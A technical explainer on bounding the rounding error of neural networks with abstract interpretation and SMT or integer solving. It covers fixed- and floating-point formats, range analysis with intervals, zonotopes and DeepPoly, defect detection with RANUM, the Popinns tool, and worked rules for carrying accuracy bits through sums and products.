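# Verifying the numerical error of neural networks with abstract interpretation and SMT solving

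## Finite-precision numbers and what is being verified

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sums. The network is designed with real numbers, but a computer keeps only a limited number of bits for each, so it rounds at almost every step. The network's numerical error is the resulting difference between the computed outputs and those of the network as designed. This error matters in practice when engineers move a trained network onto a small embedded processor, which often has only integer arithmetic. Benmaghnia, Martel and Seladji (2022) warn in *Fixed-Point Code Synthesis for Neural Networks* that the move can change the network's answers.

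Running the network on test inputs measures the error only for those inputs. In 2017 Matthieu Martel began a family of methods that bound the error for every input in a stated range. These methods count the correct bits in each value, turn the counts into integer constraints, and pass the constraints to a solver.

### Floating-point and fixed-point numbers

A binary floating-point number has a sign, a significand (its digits) of p bits, and an exponent e that places the binary point: x = ± d₀.d₁d₂… × 2^e. The decimal number 2.75 is 10.11 in binary, or 1.011 × 2^1, so a four-bit significand represents it exactly. The IEEE 754 standard sets p at 11 bits for half precision, 24 for single, 53 for double and 113 for quadruple. *Mixed Precision Tuning with Salsa*, by Damouche and Martel, reproduces the table of these values.

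Most exact results need more bits than the format has, so they must be rounded. For example, the exact sum of 2.75 and 0.5625 is 3.3125, or 1.10101 × 2^1, which needs a six-bit significand. A machine with four-bit significands rounds it to 1.101 × 2^1, or 3.25, an error of 0.0625. The IEEE 754 standard requires addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to return the exact result rounded in one of five specified ways, so the error of a single operation is easy to bound. It does not require this for functions like sine or the logarithm.

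A fixed-point number is an integer plus an agreed position for the binary point. Benmaghnia and colleagues write a format as ⟨M, L⟩, with M bits before the point and L fractional bits after it. The integer 3 is 11 in binary, so in the format ⟨1, 1⟩ it stands for 1.1, which is 1.5 in decimal. The processor handles only integers, so the programmer has to keep track of the point. For example, multiplying 1.01 by 1.01 (1.25 squared) gives 1.1001, which has four fractional bits where each factor had two. Truncating the product to two fractional bits gives 1.10, or 1.5 instead of 1.5625. Truncating a value to f fractional bits introduces an error of at most 2^−f. *Quantification of Neural Networks on Fixed-Point Architectures with Formal Guarantees* (Ben Khalifa, 2026) starts from this bound.

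A floating-point format keeps the same number of significant digits for large and small values, so its error grows with the value. In a fixed-point format, the error bound is the same for all values, which leaves small values with few correct digits.

### Precision, accuracy and a one-bit disagreement

The unit in the first place, or ufp, lets the same analysis handle both kinds. It is the exponent of a number's leading binary digit, given by ufp(x) = ⌊log₂|x|⌋, the logarithm rounded down. For example, ufp(2.75) = 1, because 2.75 lies between 2^1 and 2^2, and ufp(0.7) = −1. The ufp depends on the number and not on how a machine stores it, which is why Adjé, Ben Khalifa and Martel (2021), in *Fast and Efficient Bit-Level Precision Tuning*, can treat their method as independent of any particular arithmetic.

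Precision is the number of bits used to store a value, and accuracy is how close that value is to the exact one. Storing a value with more bits does not remove an error made earlier in the computation. For example, if the exact result is 1.0101 in binary and the machine stores 1.0110000, the precision is eight bits, but the last four add no accuracy because the error is already 0.0001, or 2^−4.

The literature counts the accurate bits in that number in two ways, which differ by one bit, and the paper by Adjé and colleagues uses both. Following a definition by Parker, they first say that x has k significant bits if its error is less than 2^(ufp(x) − k). Under this definition, they count three significant bits when 1.010 or 1.011 approximates 1.0101. A few lines later, they bound the error of a number with p significant bits by 2^(ufp(x) − p + 1), which is twice as large for the same number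 of bits.

From here on, "p accurate bits" means the more generous version:

error < 2^(ufp(x) − p + 1)

The largest p that satisfies this is ufp(x) minus the ufp of the error, which in the example is 0 − (−4) = 4. A count k in Parker's sense corresponds to p = k + 1. For a fixed-point value whose only error comes from truncation after f fractional bits, p = ufp(x) + f + 1, so two fractional bits give four accurate bits near 2.75 but only two near 0.7. Because p depends on the size of the error rather than on matching digits, 1.0101 and 1.0110 agree to four bits even though their fourth digits differ. Some formulas use ≤ instead of <, which changes the result only when the error is an exact power of two. It is one in this example, so ≤ would allow a fifth bit.

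For a requirement of ten accurate bits on a value with exponent e, Damouche and Martel give the permitted error as both 2^(e−11) and 2^(e−9) in the same sentence. Only 2^(e−9) agrees with their definition. By default, they also assume that a double-precision number has 52 accurate bits, because the machine has rounded the last of its 53. Their formula gives 53, so the default is conservative.

### Where rounding enters a layer

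A neuron computes a dot product, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function. For neuron i with inputs x_j and weights w_ij, the sum is

u_i = Σ_j w_ij · x_j + b_i

and the output is φ(u_i). The most common φ in this literature is the rectified linear unit, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. In a small network that Benmaghnia and colleagues work through, the first neuron has weights 3.5 and 0.25, inputs 2 and 0.5, and bias −2. The sum is 7 + 0.125 − 2 = 5.125, and ReLU leaves it alone.

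Rounding starts with the conversion of the weights, before any of this arithmetic. The weight 3.5 becomes the integer 112 with five fractional bits, which is exact. The neighbouring neuron has a weight of −1.06, which has no exact finite binary representation, so the generated code stores it as −543 with nine fractional bits, or about −1.0605. To compute the dot product, the code then cuts each product to the format of the result and aligns the terms before adding them. A neuron with a thousand inputs repeats these steps a thousand times. ReLU adds no error because comparing a number with zero needs no rounding. Smoother activation functions do add error. Benmaghnia and colleagues approximate the sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent with straight-line pieces and must account for the gap between the pieces and the curve. The next layer multiplies the accumulated error in its inputs by its own weights.

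Numerical analysts divide the error in a similar way. *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference guided by componentwise forward error* (2025) writes a layer as h_ℓ = φ_ℓ(W_ℓ h_(ℓ−1)) and uses two error terms, one for rounding in the matrix product, expressed as a small change to the weights, and one for error in evaluating φ_ℓ.

### Abstract interpretation and SMT solving

Abstract interpretation is a theory of approximating what programs do, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in the late 1970s. In its simplest form, the analyser runs the program on intervals instead of numbers. If x and y both lie in [1, 3], then x + y lies in [2, 6], so one calculation covers infinitely many runs. The resulting intervals can be too wide because the analysis loses detail. For x − x, a plain interval analysis subtracts [1, 3] from [1, 3] and returns [−2, 2], although the answer is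 always 0. The analysis is still sound because its result includes every value that can occur. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) explains that such a tool can raise false alarms about a correct program, but any property it establishes holds in every actual run. Martel's analysis attaches an accuracy to each interval, so that [1, 3] with 16 accurate bits means any value between 1 and 3 whose error stays within the 16-bit bound.

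A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes logical formulas about numbers and either finds values that make them all true or reports that none exist. Let p and q be the numbers of accurate bits of two operands, and suppose that the result is accurate enough if p ≥ 10 and q ≥ 8, or if p ≥ 8 and q ≥ 11. With the added condition p + q ≤ 18, the solver returns p = 10, q = 8. With p + q ≤ 17 there is no solution, so the smallest total is 18 bits. The "or" is there because, as Damouche and Martel explain, a more accurate left operand can often make up for a less accurate right one. This choice comes up at almost every operation, so a solver is used because there are far too many combinations to list.

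The unknowns in that example are bit counts. SMT solvers can also work on the values inside a network, but this is much harder. *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (2023) uses a solver to search for an input at which a network and the model it imitates differ by more than some ε. Such an input is a counterexample, and proving that none exists proves the bound. Martel's methods avoid that search by reasoning about exponents. When a program multiplies two numbers, their exponents add, so even a product leads to an affine integer constraint, which compares sums of integer unknowns multiplied by constants.

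### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"The quantized network is verified" can mean at least three things. (To quantize a network is to store its numbers in smaller formats.)

A network's numerical accuracy may mean that its computed output is close to what exact real arithmetic would give. The original program analysis uses accuracy in this sense, comparing a variable's computed value with the value it would have in real arithmetic. This is also the sense that proofs about networks most often omit. Urban and Miné note that some verification tools are sound only for an idealized program that computes with reals, so their proofs do not by themselves cover the program that runs.

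Verifying a fixed-point network may mean showing that it stays close to its floating-point original. Ben Khalifa and Martel (2024), in *Efficient Implementation of Neural Networks Usual Layers on Fixed-Point Architectures*, bound this difference, as do Benmaghnia and colleagues. In the latter's small example network, the user allows an error of 0.02. For the input they test, one output is about 74.81 in floating point and 74.82 in fixed point, a difference of 0.0106. Such a bound leaves out the original's own rounding errors. The fixed-point network's error relative to exact arithmetic is at most its difference from the original plus the original's error.

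It may instead mean that the network still makes the same decision. A classifier picks the class with the highest score. If the top two scores are 0.52 and 0.48, an error of up to 0.01 on each cannot swap them, but an error of 0.03 could. *Towards Bit-Level Dominance Preserving Quantization of Neural Classifiers* (Ben Khalifa and Martel, 2025) aims for this guarantee without bounding the scores. *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2025) also guarantees the original network's classifications.

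Benmaghnia and colleagues treat the last two as the same. For their classifiers, they interpret an error threshold as a limit on misclassification, so 0.02 would mean that at most 2 percent of inputs are misclassified. This does not follow, because a bound on the error in the scores does not limit the share of inputs that change class unless we also know how many have nearly tied scores.

### The passes, and where they came from

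*Fast and Efficient Bit-Level Precision Tuning* (Ben Khalifa, 2021), a thesis defence with the same title as the joint paper, illustrates the method with the addition z = x + y, where x is in [0.2, 0.7] and y is in [0.6, 0.8]. Range analysis comes first and puts z in [0.8, 1.5]. The ufp at the top of each range is −1 for x, −1 for y and 0 for z. Next, the forward analysis computes the accuracy of results from that of inputs. If x and y have 23 accurate bits each, both errors are below 2^−23, so their sum is below 2^−22 and z also has 23 accurate bits (leaving aside the rounding of the sum itself). The backward analysis then starts from the accuracy the user needs, which in this example is 18 bits on z, or an error below 2^−17. Errors below 2^−18 on x and y are enough for this, so each needs 18 bits. The two analyses are turned into constraints that require the final accuracy of every value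 to lie between the backward and forward figures, here 18 and 23. The solver then looks for the assignment that satisfies all the constraints with the fewest bits, which for this addition would be 18 bits for each value.

Martel's 2017 version handled ordinary floating-point programs and used the SMT solver Z3. Damouche and Martel built it into Salsa, a tool that rewrites programs to make them more accurate. From 2019 Ben Khalifa developed the method into the tool POP, and in 2021 Adjé and colleagues replaced the SMT solver with integer linear programming, which minimizes a weighted sum of integer unknowns under linear constraints. The first version for neural networks dates from 2019 and gave each neuron its own precision. In 2022 Benmaghnia and colleagues followed with a tool that writes fixed-point C code for a whole network. Ben Khalifa and Martel's 2024 paper extended the approach to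 convolutional and other common layers. Its tool, Popinns, returned to SMT solving, using a solver that can also optimize. In April 2026 Ben Khalifa reported a run of Popinns on a network with 13,305 parameters, in which Z3 solved the constraints in 0.87 seconds.

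## Bounding every value in the network first

The error of a product depends on the numbers multiplied as well as on their errors. If y carries an error of up to ε(y), multiplying it by x scales that error to |x| · ε(y). As long as x and ε(y) are both unknown, this term is a product of unknowns, and an affine constraint cannot express it. Range analysis settles the size of x in advance. Suppose that |x| never exceeds 5, so its ufp is at most 2, and that |y| never exceeds 0.7, so its ufp is at most −1. If y has p accurate bits, then

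|x| · ε(y) < 2^(ufp(x) + 1) · 2^(ufp(y) − p + 1) = 2^(ufp(x) + ufp(y) + 2 − p) = 2^(3 − p)

Adjé and colleagues run a range analysis before they generate any constraints, so that every ufp enters the constraints as a constant. The exponent is then a constant minus one integer unknown. The layer constraints in Ben Khalifa's account of Popinns also contain two constants of this kind, the base-2 logarithms (rounded up) of the largest input and the largest weight.

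### Intervals through one neuron

The simplest range analysis gives each value an interval, and intervals add as in the earlier example. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025) also gives the rules for the other steps of a neuron. Multiplying [a, b] by a weight λ gives [λa, λb] if λ is positive and [λb, λa] if it is negative. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the analyser applies it to both endpoints and gets [max(0, a), max(0, b)].

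Suppose a neuron has weights 3.5 and −2 and bias −2, and its inputs lie in [0, 2] and [0, 1]. The products of weights and inputs then lie in [0, 7] and [−2, 0]. Adding them and the bias gives [−4, 5], and ReLU turns this into [0, 5], whose upper bound has a ufp of 2. The bounds on the sum are exact, since the inputs (0, 1) and (2, 0) produce −4 and 5. The method needs only about two operations for each operation of the network.

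The ufp is that of the top of the range, so p accurate bits on [0, 5] means an error below 2^(3 − p) for every value in the range. An output of 0.1 has a ufp of −4, while an output of 5 has a ufp of 2, so the smaller output may have six fewer correct bits.

### Correlated values

Interval arithmetic can overestimate ranges from the second layer onward, because that layer's inputs all depend on the same earlier values. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example. Two inputs x₁ and x₂ lie in [0, 1], two neurons compute y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next layer adds them to get z = y₁ + y₂. Interval arithmetic puts y₁ in [0, 2] and y₂ in [−1, 1], so it puts z in [−1, 3]. But z equals 2x₁, so its true range is [0, 2]. To reach 3, x₂ would have to be 1 in the first neuron and 0 in the second.

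An affine form keeps track of the shared inputs. It writes a value as a centre plus multiples of noise symbols, each of which can be anything from −1 to 1:

x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₂

so y₁ = 1 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ and y₂ = 0.5ε₁ − 0.5ε₂

The ε₂ terms cancel in the sum, leaving z = 1 + ε₁. The analyser converts this to an interval by adding up the absolute values of the coefficients of the ε terms and extending that far on either side of the centre, which gives the exact answer [0, 2]. Several such forms together describe a set of points called a zonotope.

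Zonotopes handle weighted sums exactly, but they need an approximation for ReLU when its input can have either sign. If the input is never negative, ReLU leaves it unchanged, and if it is never positive, the output is zero. In the example, y₂ lies in [−1, 1], so it can have either sign. Over that range, ReLU(y₂) always lies between 0.5y₂ and 0.5y₂ + 0.5, so the analyser can write it as 0.5y₂ + 0.25 + 0.25ε₃, where the new noise symbol ε₃ covers the gap between the two bounds. If both neurons in the example apply ReLU, then z = 1.25 + 0.75ε₁ + 0.25ε₂ + 0.25ε₃, which lies in [0, 2.5]. The true range is still [0, 2] and plain intervals give [0, 3], so the zonotope removes half of the intervals' overestimate.

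Linear bounds also keep the correlation. DeepPoly, a widely used analysis based on them, gives each neuron a lower and an upper bound that are weighted sums of other neurons, then substitutes backwards until only the network's inputs remain. Here ReLU(y₂) ≤ 0.5y₂ + 0.5 leads to z ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5, which is again at most 2.5. General polyhedra are more precise, but Yang and colleagues rule them out for large networks because processing a ReLU can take exponential time and memory in the worst case. Finding the exact output range of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so every analyser that has to scale allows some overestimation of the range.

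### What a loose range costs

Doubling the bound on |x| raises ufp(x) by one. The other factor y then needs one more accurate bit to keep the product's error the same, and in a fixed-point format x also needs one more integer bit. A smaller increase requires an extra bit only if the bound crosses a power of two. In the example above, upper bounds of 2, 2.5 and 3 all have a ufp of 1, so the zonotope would not have saved any bits.

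The error analysis is therefore fairly tolerant of loose ranges, at least in shallow networks. But the excess multiplies with depth, because each layer starts from the intervals that the previous one produced. If every layer doubles the excess, the bounds after ten layers are about a thousand times too wide and use up ten bits.

### Overflow and invalid operations

The error rules also assume that no operation overflows. Ben Khalifa states the rule for fixed-point addition only "in absence of overflow". A format with six integer bits, one of them for the sign, and nine fractional bits holds numbers from −32 to just under 32, with a truncation error of at most 2^−9. If a sum reaches 33, a processor whose integers wrap around stores −31, and the error is 64. Whether a sum overflows depends on its range, not on the number of fractional bits, so Popinns uses its range analysis to set the number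 of integer bits and leaves the fractional bits to the solver.

Floating-point formats cover a far wider range of values, but a result that is too large becomes infinity, and an undefined operation such as 0/0 produces the special value NaN ("not a number"), which spreads through later operations. *Reliability Assurance for Deep Neural Network Architectures Against Numerical Defects* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents RANUM, a tool for finding such failures. RANUM analyses an architecture before training has fixed the weights, so it starts from ranges for the weights as well as the inputs. It computes an interval for the input of every operator and flags the operator if that interval contains any value that would make the operator fail.

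One example analyzed with RANUM is a small classifier with two inputs. The inputs, weights and biases lie in [−10, 10], so the matrix product lies in [−200, 200], and adding the bias widens this to [−210, 210]. The network then applies softmax, which turns scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and takes a logarithm. Softmax never returns zero in exact arithmetic, but it can in single precision, so RANUM gives the logarithm an input range of [0, 1] and flags it. RANUM also finds weights and an input that trigger the failure, with scores of 100.9 and −100.9. The smaller softmax output is about 10^−88 in exact arithmetic, which single precision rounds to zero. A range analysis in exact arithmetic would have missed this failure because rounding creates the invalid input.

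To save time, RANUM lets neighbouring elements of an array share one interval. Four elements with ranges [−1, 0], [0, 1], [1, 2] and [−1, 0] would all get [−1, 2]. RANUM keeps separate intervals where the detail matters most, such as for values that determine how many times a loop runs and everything used to compute them.

Li and colleagues tested RANUM on 63 real architectures with 79 known defects. RANUM detected all 79, while the earlier tool DEBAR detected 48. DEBAR missed the others mostly because it cannot handle networks whose structure PyTorch builds as the program runs. Both tools took under three seconds per case. RANUM then tries to confirm each defect by constructing a training example and an input that together cause a failure, and it succeeded in 733 of 790 runs.

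RANUM's fixes restrict values to a safe interval. It found a fix for all 79 defects when it could restrict both weights and inputs, but for only 37 when it could restrict inputs alone. Li and colleagues also compared 53 of the cases with the projects' own code and judged that 13 needed no fix, in some cases because the project only used fixed weights or test inputs. Of the other 40, they themselves rated RANUM's fix as better than the developers' in 30 (including cases where the developers had none), equivalent in 7 and worse in 3. The detection result is stronger evidence than these ratings, and it shows that even interval analysis is precise enough to be useful for finding such defects. The analysis does not bound the rounding error of a network that passes.

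### Proved ranges and sampled ranges

All the ranges so far hold for every input in the starting box. A much easier way to get ranges is to run the program on some examples and record the smallest and largest value at each point. Adjé and colleagues did this in 2021 and planned to switch to a static analyser later. In their main example, a simulated pendulum, the starting values are constants, so one run covers everything the program can do. A neural network keeps receiving new inputs, and the guarantee holds only for inputs that keep every value within its recorded range.

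Popinns also uses sampled ranges, as Bachiri (2025) describes in *Optimization and Code Verification for Embedded Systems Based on Intelligent Controllers*, a thesis written in collaboration with the tool's developers. The user supplies an array of inputs, typically part of the training set. Popinns runs the network on them and keeps the interval that covers all the results at each point in the network. Bachiri calls this an under-approximation that is "acceptable in practice" and says that a static version with affine forms is planned.

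This weakens Ben Khalifa and Martel's 2024 claim about Popinns, that they can "bound mathematically" the error between the floating-point and fixed-point networks. With sampled ranges, the bound is proved only for inputs whose values in the network stay within those ranges. Suppose the largest value in the samples is 3.9, so the tool allots two integer bits and a sign. A new input that produces 4.2 wraps around to −3.8, and ReLU turns this into 0, so the neuron is off by 4.2 no matter how many fractional bits the solver chose.

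If the n samples and the new input come from the same source at random, each of the n + 1 inputs is equally likely to give the largest value at a particular neuron, so the chance that the new input exceeds every sample there is at most 1/(n + 1). Bachiri's test network, which advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions, has 305 neurons. With 1,000 samples, the chance of a new maximum at one or more of them could be as high as 30 percent. A new maximum does no harm if it stays below the next power of two, so the real risk is probably much smaller, but sampling can't show how small. Sampling also gives no bound for inputs from a different source, which a safety case has to cover as well.

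Ben Khalifa and Martel, by contrast, describe their 2025 method for preserving a classifier's decisions as static and valid for all inputs. Computing ranges by both sampling and proof would be an easy improvement to Popinns. Where the sampled and proved bounds have the same ufp, the proved bound needs no extra bits, so the analyst can use it. Where the ufps differ, the gap shows how many more bits the stronger guarantee might need.

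### Rounding inside the analyser

A range analyser also rounds its own calculations, which can push a bound to the wrong side of the true value. PyRAT avoids this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. For the earlier sum of 3.3125, which does not fit in a four-bit significand, the analyser would record [3.25, 3.5]. The interval gets slightly wider at each step but always contains the exact result. PyRAT offers this mode only on ordinary processors, not graphics processors (GPUs), and users can turn it off for speed.

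*Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (2026) notes that few verifiers are this careful with floating-point arithmetic. Even PyRAT's guarantee applies to the network in real arithmetic, so a deployed network's values can fall outside the proved range by as much as its numerical error. An engineer should therefore widen each range by the error bound before choosing the number of integer bits, though this changes the number only when the top of the range is very close to a power of two.

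### Speed and scale

Sampling is fast, taking 0.019 seconds for the range analysis of Bachiri's test network. Static analysis requires more computation because every ReLU whose input can have either sign may add a noise symbol to a zonotope, and linear bounds need a coefficient for each earlier neuron they include.

The newest analysers can nevertheless handle networks with millions of neurons. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (November 2026) presented Scepter in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*. It ran DeepPoly on the image classifiers ResNet50, with 2.94 million neurons, and VGG-16, with 13.6 million. None of the earlier DeepPoly tools they tested finished either network, and the largest that any of those tools completed had about 968,000 neurons. On networks that both tools could handle, Scepter was on average 5.69 times as fast as auto_LiRPA, a leading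 GPU tool, and 87.4 times as fast as the older ERAN on CPUs.

Much of the gain comes from work that depends only on the network's architecture, such as finding which coefficients must be zero. Scepter does this work once and generates a program that it can reuse for other weights and input regions. Singh and colleagues prove that the program computes the same bounds as the general analyser in exact arithmetic, but the proof does not cover rounding on the GPU.

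The analysis can finish without producing tight ranges. Verifiers often start from a small region around one input, where Yang and colleagues found that a significant share of the ReLU neurons stay on one side of zero. Choosing number formats requires ranges for the whole input box, over which more neurons may fall on either side. One remedy is to split the box, analyse the pieces separately and combine the results. The reusable program helps with this. In a test of input splitting with 25 seconds per problem, Scepter proved 68 properties on which auto_LiRPA ran out of time. A network with 305 neurons is tiny by comparison, so its size does not prevent replacing the sampled ranges in Popinns with proved ones.

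## Propagating errors forward as integer bit counts

Once range analysis has determined every ufp, the forward analysis can compute the accuracy of each result from the accuracy of its operands. It handles one operation at a time and uses only integers: the ufps, the bit counts and an occasional carry.

### Intervals with an accuracy attached

Martel's abstract value is an interval with a number of accurate bits, written [l, h]#p. It stands for every number x between l and h that has at least p accurate bits, meaning its error is below 2^(ufp(x) − p + 1). For example, [1, 3]#16 includes 1.5 with any error below 2^−15 and 2.5 with any error below 2^−14.

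These values are ordered so that [l, h]#p lies below [l′, h′]#q if the first interval is inside the second and p is at least q. For example, [1, 3]#16 lies below [1, 6]#10, so anything the analyser proves about all the numbers in the second also holds for those in the first. Some pairs are unordered, such as [1, 3]#10 and [1, 6]#16, because the first has the narrower interval and the second has the better accuracy.

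When two branches of a program meet, the analyser joins their values. The join has the smallest interval containing both intervals and the lower of the two accuracies. For example, the join of [1, 3]#16 and [2, 6]#10 is [1, 6]#10. If an endpoint does not fit in the resulting number of bits, the analyser rounds it outwards. Joining all the elements of an array gives the whole array one format.

This definition compares each number's error with that number's own ufp, which is a problem near zero. A value of 0.001 in [0, 5]#16 would need a far smaller error than a value of 5, and zero has no leading digit at all. Adjé and colleagues avoid this by using a single ufp for each point in the program. If they use the ufp of the top of the range, as in the range analysis above, p accurate bits give one absolute error bound for the whole interval.

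### Adding two numbers

Let the computed values x and y have p and q accurate bits, and write a for ufp(x) and b for ufp(y). If the exact values are x + e_x and y + e_y, then the exact sum is

(x + e_x) + (y + e_y) = (x + y) + (e_x + e_y)

The errors simply add. Writing ε(x) and ε(y) for their sizes, the accuracy of the result is the distance between the leading digit of the sum and the leading digit of its error:

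r = ufp(x + y) − ufp(ε(x) + ε(y))

The analyser does not know the errors, only that ε(x) < 2^(a − p + 1) and ε(y) < 2^(b − q + 1). Their leading digits are therefore at positions a − p and b − q at most. Let m be the larger of these two positions. Both errors are below 2^(m + 1), so their sum is below 2^(m + 2) and its leading digit is at position m or lower, or at m + 1 if the addition carries. This gives the integer rule

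r = ufp(x + y) − max(a − p, b − q) − carry

where the carry is 0 or 1.

Subtraction uses the same rule with ufp(x − y), because the two errors may have opposite signs and add up in the worst case. It can lose many bits. If 3.0 and 2.75 each have 16 accurate bits, both errors have their leading digit at position −15 at most, and the difference of 0.25 has a ufp of −2. Allowing one bit for a carry, the result has r = −2 + 15 − 1 = 12 accurate bits. The absolute error has at most doubled, but the result is much smaller than the operands.

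So far the rule assumes that the machine adds x and y exactly. If it rounds the result to P bits, the rounding adds an error of up to 2^(ufp(x + y) − P). Adjé and colleagues include this term in their error formula but drop it from the constraint, on the grounds that r never exceeds P. For a 16-bit result computed in double precision, the rounding error is only 2^−38 of the permitted error, so dropping it hardly matters. The omission matters more in a small fixed-point format, where rounding alone can use up half of the permitted error if r equals P.

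### When to add the carry

Martel's 2017 rule adds the carry only if a − p and b − q are equal. This can miss a carry, because an error with its leading digit at position m can be anything from 2^m to just under 2^(m + 1). The rule would be right if every error were exactly a power of two, since 2^m + 2^m = 2^(m + 1), while 2^m + 2^(m − 1) still has its leading digit at position m.

*Floating-Point Mixed Precision Tuning by Static Analysis* (Ben Khalifa, 2019) shows the problem in one of the method's own examples, drawn bit by bit. Adding 3.0 and 1.0, each with 16 accurate bits, gives 4.0 with 17. The error positions, 1 − 16 = −15 and 0 − 16 = −16, differ, so there is no carry and r = 2 + 15 = 17. The extra bit appears because the sum has reached the next power of two while the recorded error has stayed the same.

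The error on 3.0 can be nearly 2^−14 and the error on 1.0 nearly 2^−15, so the error on the sum can be nearly 1.5 × 2^−14. Seventeen accurate bits on 4.0 allow an error of only 2^−14, so the rule is slightly too optimistic. The formula with the real errors and the integer rule with a carry both give 16 bits. Parker's way of counting bits does not help, because it halves both the operand errors and the permitted error.

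If the machine has just rounded both operands to the nearest 16-bit number, their errors are at most half of these limits and 17 is correct. But the rule is also meant for values that carry earlier errors, and for those the shortfall can grow. Suppose a running total has an error just under 2^(m + 1), and the program adds 100 terms whose errors are just under 2^m. The positions always differ, so the 2017 rule never adds a carry and the recorded bound stays at 2^(m + 1). The real error can come close to 51 times that bound, a difference of nearly six bits.

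Adding a carry every time is safe here but very wasteful. Each of the 100 additions doubles the recorded bound, adding 100 bits in total, although six bits would be enough to cover all the errors together. In their simplest version, Adjé and colleagues always set the carry to 1, which they call "correct but pessimistic". Ben Khalifa's 2019 rule drops the carry only when the digits of the two errors do not overlap.

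### From numbers to intervals

To add two intervals, the analyser applies the rule to their endpoints. Damouche and Martel do this for [1, 3]#16 + [1, 3]#16:

| Sum of endpoints | Accurate bits by the 2017 rule |
|---|---|
| 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0 | 16 |
| 1.0 + 3.0 = 4.0 | 17 |
| 3.0 + 1.0 = 4.0 | 17 |
| 3.0 + 3.0 = 6.0 | 16 |

The result is [2, 6]#16. It takes the smallest count because an abstract value's accuracy must hold for every number in the interval, and a bit gained at 4.0 is not available at 2.0 or 6.0. Here, taking the smallest count also keeps the optimistic 17 out of the result, since a carry in every row would make all four counts 16.

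However, the worst case can fall inside the interval rather than at an endpoint, because accuracy jumps whenever a value passes a power of two. For example, x = 1 and y = 2 both lie in [1, 3]. Their errors can again add up to nearly 1.5 × 2^−14, but their sum is 3.0, whose ufp is only 1. Sixteen accurate bits on 3.0 allow an error of 2^−14, so this sum may have only 15.

The result is sound if accuracy is measured relative to the top of the range. Sixteen bits on a range with a ufp of 2 then mean an error below 2^−13 everywhere in the range, and two errors below 2^−14 add up to less than that. Using one ufp per range fixes both this problem and the one at zero.

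### Multiplying two numbers

For a product, the exact value is

(x + e_x)(y + e_y) = xy + x · e_y + y · e_x + e_x · e_y

The error consists of the last three terms. Each is a product of unknowns, so the analyser bounds every factor by a power of two, as before. This gives |x| · ε(y) < 2^(a + b − q + 2) and |y| · ε(x) < 2^(a + b − p + 2). The third term is below 2^(a + b − p − q + 2), which is smaller than either of these bounds, and Martel drops it. The leading digits of the two remaining terms are at positions a + b − q + 1 and a + b − p + 1 at most, so the rule for addition gives

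r = ufp(xy) − max(a + b − p + 1, a + b − q + 1) − carry

The relation is linear because multiplying powers of two adds their exponents, and r, p and q are the only unknowns. The maximum is not a difficulty either, because the solver can treat it as two inequalities that must both hold:

r ≤ ufp(xy) − a − b − 1 + p − carry

r ≤ ufp(xy) − a − b − 1 + q − carry

The 2017 rule adds the carry when p = q. Encoding that condition requires an "if", which an SMT solver can handle. Using a constant carry removes the condition and leaves only the inequalities.

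Multiplying 3.0, with 16 accurate bits, by 1.5, with 12, gives 4.5, which has a ufp of 2. The leading bits of the two error terms are at positions −14 and −10. Without a carry, the result has 12 accurate bits, which allow an error of about 0.00195. The actual error can reach 3 × 2^−11 + 1.5 × 2^−14, or about 0.00156, so 12 bits is correct and including a carry would give one bit fewer than necessary. In general, ufp(xy) is either a + b or a + b + 1, where a and b are the ufps of x and y, so with a carry the product has one or two fewer accurate bits than its less accurate factor.

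Dropping the third term is not quite safe, even with a carry. Suppose x and y are both 1.99 with four accurate bits, which allow errors below 0.125. The rule gives the product three accurate bits, or an error below 0.5. If the exact values are both 2.114, an error of 0.124 each, the exact product is about 4.469 and the computed one about 3.960, so the error is 0.509. The dropped term is smaller than each of the other two, but it can raise their sum above a power of two. The possible excess is about 3 percent at four bits and less than one part in 100,000 at 16 bits. It arises only when both values and both errors are almost at their limits, and one spare bit would cover it.

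The product rule of Adjé and colleagues has a larger gap. Their constraint contains a carry of 1 but also subtracts 1, so a product can have as many accurate bits as its less accurate factor. In their pendulum example, two 22-bit factors give a 22-bit product. But if both factors are 1.4, with four accurate bits and errors of 0.12, the error on the product is about 0.35, while four accurate bits on 1.96 allow only 0.125. The rule above, with a carry, gives two bits, which allow an error of 0.5. The rules differ because Adjé and colleagues multiply the lower bounds of the values and errors, whereas a worst-case analysis needs the upper bounds. Their constraint can therefore require up to two bits too few at each multiplication.

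### What restricting errors to powers of two costs

Other analysers keep the error as a real-valued interval. Goubault and Putot's *Static Analysis of Finite Precision Computations* describes one of these, Fluctuat. For each variable, Fluctuat stores the range of its floating-point values, the range it would have in real arithmetic, and the error between them. It splits the error into a separate interval for each operation that contributed to it. For a sum, it adds the error intervals of the operands and the new rounding error. For a product, it uses the full formula, including the term that Martel's rule drops.

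In one test, Fluctuat analysed (x − 1)⁴ for x in [0, 1] in single precision. It bounded the error by 4.2 × 10^−7 for the product of four factors and by 2.1 × 10^−6 for the expanded polynomial, in less than 0.01 seconds. Rounding these two bounds up to powers of two would give about 4.8 × 10^−7 and 3.8 × 10^−6, so rounding once loosens a bound by less than one bit. Martel's integer analysis rounds at every operation, and these increases can multiply.

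*Propagation of Roundoff Errors in Finite Precision Computations* (Martel, 2002) uses a decimal example to show how much accuracy one multiplication can lose. It multiplies 621.3, with an error of 0.05, by 1.287, with an error of 0.0005. The first error contributes 0.06435 to the error in the result, the second contributes 0.31065, and the product of the two errors contributes 0.000025, for a total of 0.375025. Rounding the result to four digits adds another 0.0131.

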